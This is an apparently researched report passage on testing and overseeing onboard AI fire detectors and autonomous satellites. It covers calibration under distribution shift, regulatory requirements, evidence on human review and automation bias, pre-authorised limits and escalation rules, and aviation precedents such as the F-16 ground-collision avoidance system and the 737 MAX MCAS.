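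Before each stage, the operator should write down which results would allow it to continue and which would make it stop. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad month when customers are waiting. A good result applies only to the conditions of that stage, so three months without a serious error in spring are weak evidence that the score will be reliable in August.

### When conditions change

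Distribution shift can reduce a model's accuracy, its calibration or both. Traba and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy when they ran their model, trained on Sentinel-2 images, on a public set of images from another satellite, Landsat 8, without retraining it. Its F1 score was 0.816, compared with 0.986 on their own test data. Retraining on images from the new set raised it to 0.909. Some of the initial drop may come from the labels, because people had marked the fires in the Landsat 8 test set by hand. The researchers regard the results as evidence that the model generalises well, which is reasonable for a detector used with a new sensor, but an operator that had expected an F1 of 0.986 would have greatly overestimated its performance.

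Studies of other kinds of data show that calibration suffers too. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods on images, text and other data, using inputs increasingly unlike the training data. Calibration generally deteriorated as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked much less well after a shift than on familiar data, so a good reliability diagram from the original test did not ensure good calibration later. Averaging several separately trained networks held up best, but this multiplies the computing a satellite has to do. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found more encouraging results for newer image models, especially those that do not use convolutions. The small wildfire networks from OroraTech and from Traba and colleagues use convolutions, so the finding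 may not apply to them.

A shift in the input data can raise a model's error rate even when each image looks familiar. ECSS warns that the model may start to receive more of the cases it handles badly. For example, if a model misses many peatland fires and a drought causes a larger share of fires to occur on peatland, its overall miss rate rises even though neither the model nor the sensor has changed.

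Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an operator takes 99 confirmed fires that the model was not trained on and ranks them by score. If the operator uses the tenth-lowest score as the threshold, the next fire has at most a 10% chance of scoring below it. This is because the next fire is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only ten of those places are below the threshold. The guarantee holds however the model works, even if its scores are not calibrated.

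The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms, so a poor model may need a threshold so low that the alerts are useless. The guaranteed miss rate is an average over all fires, and the rate could be higher for one type, such as peatland fires. It is also an average over all the sets of 99 fires the operator might have collected. If the operator uses the lowest of the 99 scores as its threshold, the expected miss rate is 1%, but there is a 37% chance that the actual rate is higher. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 299 fires, the same number as before.

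Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that the next fire comes from the same mix of conditions as earlier ones, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive, which keeps the long-run error rate near its target even when conditions change. A weather service learns the next day whether it rained, but a fire-detection operator may learn about a missed fire weeks later or never, which makes the method harder to use for fire detection.

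### Testing again after every change

A new version of a model can be worse at something the old one did well. ECSS notes that training has a random element, so the same procedure on the same data can produce a different model each time. A model retrained to ignore sunlight on roofs may start to miss small fires near villages. The developer therefore needs to repeat the whole test on each new version, including the separate results for each type of land, with images not already used to choose between versions.

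Changes to the satellite are also a reason to test the score again. OroraTech's data came from two generations of its instrument on nine satellites, and Rötzer and colleagues want more data from the underrepresented satellites. An operator that copies a model to a new satellite should not assume that the new sensor has the same noise. An ageing sensor, a new region or a new season is reason to repeat at least the comparison with independent detections.

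### What space standards and aviation regulators ask for

Space engineers in Europe have detailed advice on testing machine learning but few binding requirements. The general software standard from ECSS (2025) covers verification and validation for satellites, launchers and ground systems. But according to the ECSS handbook, the existing requirements suit software that follows fixed rules, and teams cannot use them to verify machine learning for critical applications. The handbook offers guidance and leaves each project to define its own standard. It does not cover category A software, the most critical class, whose failure could be catastrophic.

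As of October 2025, a dedicated standard on machine learning software was in production or planned, according to a chart from ECSS (2025). ESA also has a project to develop a testing framework and try it on three uses, including Earth observation.

Aviation is closer to formal rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA presents them as a response to the EU AI Act and a basis for allowing AI in more areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

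An operational design domain is a written description of the conditions in which a system may be used, an idea ECSS took from EASA's earlier guidance. For a fire model, the description could list the sensor, types of land, seasons, cloud cover and viewing angles. Developers can then check whether the test data cover every listed condition, and operators can see when they are about to use the model outside those conditions.

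The two texts differ mainly in enforcement, since an aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft, while ECSS guidance usually matters only if a customer writes it into a contract. Neither text is aimed at the hardest satellite cases. The EASA proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), but a satellite that acts between ground contacts is closer to advanced automation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists advanced automation among the subjects for further work between 2024 and 2027. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates models that are fixed before use from those that keep learning in service, but it is a plan and sets no requirements.

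### What an operator should demand

Since no binding standard does the work for it, an operator has to put its demands in the contract with the maker. Before it lets anyone act on a score, it should have:

- the miss rate and the proportion of false alerts as separate figures, for each main type of land and season, with the number of independent events behind each;
- a reliability diagram for the exact version that will fly, based on data that nobody used for training or recalibration;
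- the share of real events in the test data, and a corrected probability for the region where the service will run;
- results from a period in orbit without authority, including scenes with no event, checked against a source other than the model;
- a description of the conditions the tests covered, and of what the satellite does outside them or when a memory check fails;
- a list of the changes that require a new test, and the name of the person who can suspend the model.

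Which test matters most depends on what the score controls. For a filter that deletes images, it is the miss rate, because a missed image is lost, while a false alarm only uses some bandwidth. For a service that sends helicopters, the operator also needs to know how many alerts are false on an ordinary day. If the maker has no reliability diagram, the operator can still use the score to decide which images to send down first, and leave the decision about the helicopter to someone who has seen the image.

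## Whether human review improves the decision

An operator that has tested its model well can still require a person to review each decision before it takes effect. Supporters argue that people notice things the model was not built for, such as a festival bonfire, and that a person can answer for the decision afterwards. Opponents reply that review takes time, and that reviewers tend to accept the model's output or stop paying attention to it. Much of this dispute is about how people behave, which experiments can test.

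### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and similar glints still trigger false fire alerts.

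Petrov later said that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he did not fully trust the new system. None of this was in the satellite data. The software was designed to detect rocket exhaust and did not factor in how unlikely it was that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

The Petrov case shows that a reviewer can stop a disastrous error, but not how often reviewers do so. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. The case is also famous because Petrov was right, and nobody has a complete list of officers who forwarded false warnings. His decision is no evidence that a reviewer would recognise a real attack, because no attack ever came and an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would also have been right every time.

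### Experiments on people who check AI advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to defer to a machine. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand and apply the definitions in the instructions. A duty officer may similarly find wrong coordinates easy to spot but fail to recognise a hot factory roof, which takes knowledge of thermal images.

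Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the result were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven without looking at them would have scored 57%. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They let more errors through, but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A fire service that makes officers write a justification for dismissing an alert, but not for following one, should expect a similar effect.

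Expertise helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
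|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no readings without AI for comparison. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did include decisions made without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Correct AI advice made participants much more likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

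These experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task from their own work, including all four that found none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the AI's assessments into their notes. But this does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

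People also reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which concern for their image led participants to follow an AI less often. They knew that its recommendations were 85% accurate, but replaced some of them with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, to 78.2%. An officer who wants to look independent could reject a true fire alert for the same reason.

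Adding a person to a good model does not always produce a better result than the model achieves alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) report in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* that their automated system was 38.93% more accurate than people with experience of disasters, including victims and volunteers. These people worked without the AI's scores, so the study does not test whether human review improves the system's decisions.

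### Alarm fatigue

A duty officer also has to decide whether yet another alarm deserves attention. In 2014 Drew and colleagues reported that patient monitors in five intensive care units produced more than 2.5 million alarms in one month. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 88.8% were false. Hospital staff who hear this many alarms may respond late or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

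In a laboratory experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarm. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter. Matching is a poor strategy when missing a real event does serious harm. In the earlier wildfire example, 8 of 108 alerts were real, and the fire service did best by answering all of them. If its officers answered only 7.4% of the alerts, chosen at random, they would send eight crews and on average reach fewer than one of the eight fires.

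Frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied warnings of possible conflicts between aircraft at five US air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the warnings were false, but controllers at the centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore them. Controllers can check a warning at a glance because the aircraft are on the radar screen, whereas an officer who receives only coordinates has to find someone with a view of the forest.

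### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

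Green also objects that a rule requiring review can make a bad system look safe, and can shift blame from the managers who chose the system to the employee who used it. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge cannot look up the answer and may not learn it for years, but a lookout can confirm a fire within minutes. Green's criticism is therefore less convincing when the reviewer can check the facts, but it applies fully to an officer who sees only a score and a pair of coordinates.

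Green does not conclude that organisations should let algorithms decide alone. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would first have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of review works, and then obtain public approval. A private satellite operator has no comparable democratic process, but it can give the same evidence to its licensing authority and customers.

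### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to their design, which is mainly the maker's responsibility. Oversight must aim "to prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", in the words that Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

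- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A fire detector that people can monitor and stop might therefore comply without ground review. But if the stop command can reach the satellite only once every 90 minutes, this oversight is probably not effective for actions that take seconds.

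Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A deployer must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the maker and suspend use. These duties fall on the organisation, so a fire service that assigned oversight to an untrained officer could not answer a complaint merely by blaming the officer.

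The duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26.

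Systems already on the market by then generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A public fire service could therefore use an older detector for more than two years after the rules start to apply to new ones.

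### Whether a fire detector is high-risk

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates emergency calls from people, and AI intended to dispatch emergency services or set priorities among dispatches. A satellite image is not a call from a person, so AI that analyses one is covered by this point only if it is intended for dispatching or for setting those priorities.

| Use the maker intends | High-risk under point 5(d)? |
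|---|---|
| Maps of past fires for insurers and researchers | No |
| Alerts to a forestry company's own staff | Probably not |
| Alerts to a fire service, whose officer decides what to do | Arguable |
| A ranked list from which a fire service sends crews | Probably |
| A feed into software that dispatches fire engines by itself | Almost certainly |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support reading the entry according to a system's purpose. Under the draft, human involvement cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, and several AI components count as one system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. A maker could therefore not avoid the rules by splitting the work between an onboard model that detects fires and a separate model on the ground that ranks them for dispatch.

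The third row is the difficult one. The maker can argue that the detector only reports heat and that a person decides whether to dispatch anyone. It might also rely on the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, but the draft reserves that exemption for functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The detector does not fit that description well, because its alert may determine whether a crew leaves the station. The better reading is that the detector is high-risk if the maker sells it to fire services as a dispatch tool, but probably not if the maker sells a general heat map that a fire service happens to consult.

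The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. High-risk classification could also help a farmer who sues the maker, since a breach of the Act could trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect. Annex III does not list steering a satellite away from a collision, so a model that does only this would not be high-risk under that annex.

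### A ten-minute deadline and a contact every 90 minutes

Suppose a satellite can reach a ground station once every 90 minutes, and the operator has promised to report each fire within ten minutes of detection. Sending the alert takes one minute and review takes three. If fires are equally likely to appear at any point between contacts, and each contact counts as a single moment, the results are:

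| Route to the ground | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Next ground contact | 10% on time, average delay 46 minutes | 6.7% on time, average delay 49 minutes |
| Relay through another satellite | 1 minute | Just over 4 minutes |

Without a relay, the operator will miss its promised deadline at least nine times out of ten, whether or not anyone reviews the alerts. To review the alerts and still meet the deadline every time, it would need a contact at least every six minutes, or 15 in each 90-minute period.

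With a relay, there is time for human review if the satellite also sends a small part of the image. A square of 64 by 64 pixels in three infrared bands, at two bytes per value, is about 25 kilobytes, which a slow link of 10 kilobits per second can carry in 20 seconds. An operator that says it has no time for review may therefore have chosen not to send the image.

Waiting for the full image can cancel the benefit of human review. In the wildfire example, answering all 108 alerts had a net benefit of €1.06 million. Suppose a reviewer correctly dismisses 90 of the 100 false alarms but also dismisses one of the eight real fires. The fire service then sends 17 crews at a cost of €85,000 and averts €1.4 million of damage. Ignoring the reviewer's pay, the net benefit rises to about €1.32 million. If the reviewer waits for the next ground contact, and the delay halves the damage that crews can avert,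 the net benefit falls to €615,000. In this example, review is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the damage averted by less than about 18%.

The fire service can also send one vehicle at once, so that the review delays only the helicopter.

Waiting for human approval doesn't work when a satellite has to turn its camera towards a target ahead. The satellite travels about 1,350 kilometres during a three-minute review, so the target may be far behind it by the time anyone approves the turn. For such actions, the operator must either give up the opportunity or set limits in advance on what the satellite may do without approval.

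### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Their framework covers whether reviewers have the right information, can interpret it and can act on what they find. For a fire alert, reviewers therefore need time, independent information, authority and a manageable number of alerts.

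Reviewers need enough time for each alert even on the busiest day. At three minutes per alert, one officer with no other work can review 20 an hour. OroraTech's satellites pass over fire-prone regions around the daily peak of fire activity, so alerts are likely to arrive together. If 60 come in within an hour, the fire service needs three reviewers, or a single officer has one minute for each alert. The operator can reduce the number of alerts by merging neighbouring detections. It can also raise the threshold, but then the satellite will miss more fires.

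Information is independent if it can contradict the model. Petrov had ground radar. A fire officer might have a lookout, an emergency call or data from another satellite. The score from the same onboard model is not independent, and a second model trained on the same images may repeat the first one's errors. An officer who knows how to read the image can look in it for the cause of the heat. Green cites evidence that people make better use of an algorithm if they give their own judgement before seeing its suggestion. The software could therefore show the image first and the score only after the officer has given a judgement.

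Officers also need authority to refuse, and refusing should take no more effort than agreeing. An officer who must wake a superior to dismiss an alert, but can send a crew with one click, will probably send the crew. Gaube and colleagues also warn against productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Managers should not set a quota for disagreements with the model either, because that pressure is just as harmful.

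Even a reviewer with all of this sees only the alerts that arrive, and so cannot correct the system when it fails to send one. To address those failures, the organisation needs people who study the system's performance over weeks and can have it retrained or withdrawn. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight.

An operator can test its reviewers as it tests its model, by putting old images with known answers into the queue and recording how many real fires the officers dismiss and how many false alarms they accept. This takes as many cases as testing a model, so 29 independent fires with none dismissed would show that officers dismiss fewer than 10% of real fires. The test should include the end of a night shift and a run of false alarms, since an officer who does well on a quiet morning may do much worse then.

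## Limits set in advance for actions nobody reviews

When a satellite has to act before anyone can review the decision, its operator can specify in advance which actions it may take and under what conditions. This is called pre-authorised action, and it predates onboard AI. Spacecraft have long switched to a safe mode after a fault because engineers decided before launch that they should. Setting limits in advance gives people weeks to consider decisions that a duty officer would have to make in minutes.

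### Where authority passes to the spacecraft

Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, propose six levels modelled on those for cars and aircraft.

| Level | What the spacecraft does by itself | What the ground still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters safe mode after a fault | Everything else |
| 1 | Reports on its own condition and surroundings | Gives every command |
| 2 | Forecasts risks and drafts plans to deal with them | Decides whether to carry out a plan |
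| 3 | Carries out its own plans against faults and risks | Approves plans for the mission |
| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans | Monitors regularly and helps to plan new missions |
| 5 | Sets the aims of the mission as well | Looks in occasionally |

At Level 3 the spacecraft gains authority over faults and risks, and at Level 4 it gains authority over the mission. A Starlink satellite that avoids debris on its own is at Level 3 in that respect. According to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026), it may move without waiting to coordinate with the other object's operator.

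CogniSAT-6 is harder to assign to a single level. In a July 2025 test with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it chose its own target and turned towards it, working from an image of the ground 500 kilometres ahead, according to Ubotica. That left little more than a minute to choose and turn. Choosing what to photograph is a mission decision, so the satellite was arguably at Level 4 for that task, though not for changing its orbit. A single level therefore describes a satellite poorly, and an operator needs to set limits for each action separately. Baker and Phillips intended their levels mainly for explaining autonomy to lawmakers and the public, and concede that they offer designers little help.

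"Ground approval" does not have to come from a person either. In a second paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), Baker and Phillips give ground systems six levels of their own, and from Level 3 the ground software can act on risks without human approval. A Level 2 satellite that requests permission before acting might therefore get it from another program. An operator that promises its customers ground approval should tell them who or what gives it.

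### Matching the permission to the action

Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects to software that treats a risk score as authorisation. In the NASA process he describes, staff screen for close approaches, assess the risk, and plan a manoeuvre only after interpreting the evidence. Software that compares one number with a threshold can skip that interpretation. Mediasat credits ESA with a proposal to separate three things: assessing the situation and its uncertainty, deciding what to do in view of the consequences, and having the authority to do it. Operators could approve small, reversible corrections in advance, while large orbit changes would face stricter conditions.

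The same approach works for satellites that only take pictures. The suitable arrangement depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and how much time there is.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag an image for early download | Yes | Until the next ground contact | Free action |
| Alert a fire service | Partly, by sending a correction | Minutes | Action with later review |
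| Delete an image | No | Usually days, until the memory fills | Action only after a second confirmation |
| Make a small avoidance manoeuvre | Partly, but the propellant is gone | Hours, sometimes without a ground contact | Action only after a second confirmation |
| Make a large orbit change, or move near a crewed station | Seldom | Usually days | No action without approval |

In OroraTech's *A Low-Latency, Multi-Sensor Framework For Global Wildfire Intelligence* (2026), customers report having 60 seconds after an alert to decide whether to send a helicopter team, and most find data more than an hour old barely usable. A satellite that waited to confirm its alerts before sending them would often be too late. The operator can instead send the alert at once, mark it as unconfirmed and correct it afterwards.

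Deleting images is rarely so urgent. Suppose a satellite has 500 gigabytes of memory, collects 100 gigabytes a day and can send 60 to the ground. The memory takes more than 12 days to fill, which leaves time for a second check of the images the filter rejected.

For a small manoeuvre, the confirmation could be a separate calculation showing that the new path does not lead towards another satellite. The satellite needs an instruction for when that calculation cannot finish in time, because staying on course is also a decision and could be worse than manoeuvring.

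### Limits on the total

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham quoted by Infobae, says an avoidance manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million, but not to zero. Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 manoeuvres in the year to May 2026. If each left a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in a year would be about 30%.

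Lewis's round figure is probably too high for Starlink, whose satellites already manoeuvre when the collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million. If each manoeuvre reduced the risk to a tenth of that threshold, the fleet's chance of a collision would be about 1% a year. SpaceX's forecasts imply more than a million manoeuvres a year from 2030, which would raise that chance to about 3%. The operator therefore needs a limit for the whole fleet as well as a threshold for each encounter.

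Satellites that change their own orbits need a separate limit on propellant use. Pearl, Warner and Lee (2026), in *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites*, simulated two satellites that changed orbit to observe fires their own software had detected. Their combined changes in speed were limited to 2 kilometres per second over 14 days, and in each period before the last they could use at most half of what remained. They collected about three times as much useful data as satellites that kept to their orbits, but used 85% of the allowance in the two weeks. An operator that wants its satellites to last for years would have to set a much lower limit.

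### An escalation rule from disaster response

An escalation rule tells a system when to stop acting alone and hand the decision to a person. Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, proposed one in January for software that warns city residents of floods and heatwaves. The software runs on the ground, but a satellite operator could adapt the rule. It has three conditions:

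1. The uncertainty of the risk estimate, *u*, is no higher than a set limit.
2. The possible harm, *h*, is no higher than another limit. Lim defines it as the number of people exposed multiplied by the severity of the hazard.
3. Enough of the safety budget, *b*, remains for the action.

If all three conditions hold, the system may act alone, for example by notifying particular residents or moving supplies into position. If any condition fails, the system sends the decision and the evidence to an operator. It logs the case either way.

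The safety budget limits how much the system may do before someone checks. In Lim's examples, the first notifications reach no more than 20% of the people at risk within two minutes, and the system withdraws or corrects a message within three minutes if the estimated risk falls far enough. An operator must always confirm before the system sounds a citywide siren or opens shelters.

Suppose a satellite operator adopts the rule for fire alerts. Under it, the estimated range for the probability of fire can be no wider than 20 percentage points, the affected area can contain at most 1,000 people, and the satellite can send at most 20 alerts per pass.

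| Estimated probability of fire | People in the area | Alerts already sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–75% | 200 | 5 | The satellite sends the alert |
| 10–70% | 200 | 5 | A person decides, because the range is too wide |
| 85–95% | 8,000 | 5 | A person decides, because too many people are at risk |
| 60–75% | 200 | 20 | A person decides, because the budget is used up |

The satellite's confidence is highest for the fire in the third row, which also threatens the most people, yet the alert has to wait. The wait might last a minute in a city control room, but on a satellite without a relay it could last until the next ground contact. This weakness arises because *h* measures the harm the disaster could do, while the need for human approval depends on the harm a mistaken action could do. A mistaken message to a duty officer does little harm even if 8,000 people live nearby, but a mistaken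 evacuation order could do a great deal. A satellite operator should therefore base the second limit on the action, and specify what the satellite does when it cannot reach anyone.

The rule is still only a design. Lim calls the system that would use it a vision, leaves its development to future work and gives no values for the limits on *u* and *h*. The tests covered the recommendations that the wider warning system writes, using simulations, a study of 52 people and a pilot in one city. The share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the typical response time fell from 20.3 minutes to 11.7. These results are encouraging for the wording of warnings, but they do not show how often the rule would let the system act wrongly. One calibration chart compares the predicted risk with how often people acted on the advice, but the rule depends on how well the predicted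 risk matches how often floods occur.

### Cross-checks that can replace ground review

A second confirmation can come from another satellite pass, a different kind of sensor or a simple rule. Bayes' theorem gives the value of a second detection:

odds after = odds before × P(second detection | fire) ÷ P(second detection | no fire)

In the earlier example, 8 of 108 alerts were real fires, so the odds that an alert was real were 8 to 100. Suppose a different sensor then checks each place, and it detects 80% of the real fires and mistakes 5% of the false alarms for fires. A second detection multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, so they become 128 to 100, a probability of 56%. If the second sensor detects nothing, the odds fall to about 1.7 to 100, a probability of about 1.7%, which is below the fire service's 2.5% threshold for sending a crew.

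A system that sent only confirmed alerts would also lose an average of 1.6 of the eight fires, because the second sensor misses 20% of them. This is another reason to send fire alerts before confirmation and then use the second sensor to raise or lower their priority.

The result depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If the same model analyzes the same greenhouse roof again in similar sunlight, it may repeat 60% of its false alarms. A second detection then multiplies the odds of fire by only 0.80/0.60, which raises the probability from 7.4% to just under 10%.

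The simulation by Pearl and colleagues shows that repeated looks can produce probabilities that are far too high. Their software takes the model's first score as the starting probability. Each later detection multiplies the odds by the new score divided by an assumed false alarm rate of about 31%. With the model's average score of 72%, the probability rises to 86% after the second look, 93% after the third and 97% after the fourth. Above 95%, the satellites treat the place as a priority target. If those probabilities were right, no more than about eight of the 160 targets on the final list should have been false, but 37 were. Two likely reasons are that the same model scored every look and that the researchers derived the false alarm rate from a general measure of accuracy instead of counting false alarms.

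A different type of sensor is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake. IO+ describes a system in which a suspicious detection at sea can prompt a check by radar satellites, which work through cloud and in the dark. A ship or uncrewed vessel can then inspect the place. OroraTech compares fire detections across satellites, separate algorithms and weather data. It gives the example of a Chinese weather satellite, FY-3E, whose images contained stripes that the software detected as heat. Another image from the same instrument could have had the same stripes.

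These comparisons happen on the ground, after the satellite has sent its message. OroraTech's own constellation also scans only twice a day, so its next pass usually comes too late to confirm a new fire. The company plans to have more than 80 satellites from 2027, enough for a pass about every 30 minutes.

A simple rule needs no second satellite. OroraTech filters out known industrial sites, solar panels and permanent hot spots. A satellite could carry a list of these places itself, since 100,000 pairs of coordinates at eight bytes per pair take up under a megabyte. For manoeuvres, a rule could block any engine burn longer than ten seconds, whatever the model recommends. Engineers can test such a rule far more completely than a neural network, and it keeps working when the model fails unexpectedly.

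A blocking rule can also be wrong, for example when a wildfire reaches a refinery on the list of permanent hot spots. The satellite should therefore send blocked detections with low priority instead of discarding them.

### Two aircraft systems with different limits

Aviation has long used software that takes control from people. Two such systems, neither of which used a trained model, show how much the limits on that software matter.

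The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the system waits until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft, then rolls the jet upright and pulls up. It then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any time.

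The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is designed first to avoid causing harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Acting late serves the second aim, because a pilot who is conscious and aware of the danger will normally have pulled up already. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. The system pulled it up, and he survived. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. This is the Air Force's own count and depends on judging that each jet would otherwise have crashed, though that is easy to judge when the pilot is unconscious and the jet is in a steep dive.

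Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, had much looser limits. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. If a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push it down. An early version could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when readings of both the nose angle and the forces on the aircraft were high. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the force condition so that MCAS would also work at low speed. The system then depended on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

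MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it, with no limit on the number of times. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157 people. Pilots could switch off the motor that moved the tail surface, but they had to work out the cause amid several other warnings, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The Ethiopian crew switched the motor off, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the surface back by hand.

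| | F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| When it acted | Just before a crash became unavoidable | Whenever one sensor showed the nose too high |
| How often | One recovery, then control went back to the pilot | Repeatedly, with no limit |
| Check on the input | Predicted path compared with a terrain map | None against the second sensor |
| Override | Immediate | Only for a few seconds, unless the crew cut the power |
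| Record | At least ten pilots saved | Two crashes, 346 deaths |

Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors, act only once for each high-nose event and never push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. A satellite operator could copy the first two changes, for example by requiring two sources of tracking data to agree and allowing only one burn per encounter until new data arrive. The third has no equivalent because a satellite has no pilot to counter a burn, so the limit on the size of each burn has to be stricter.

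### Who approves, who suspends and when approval ends

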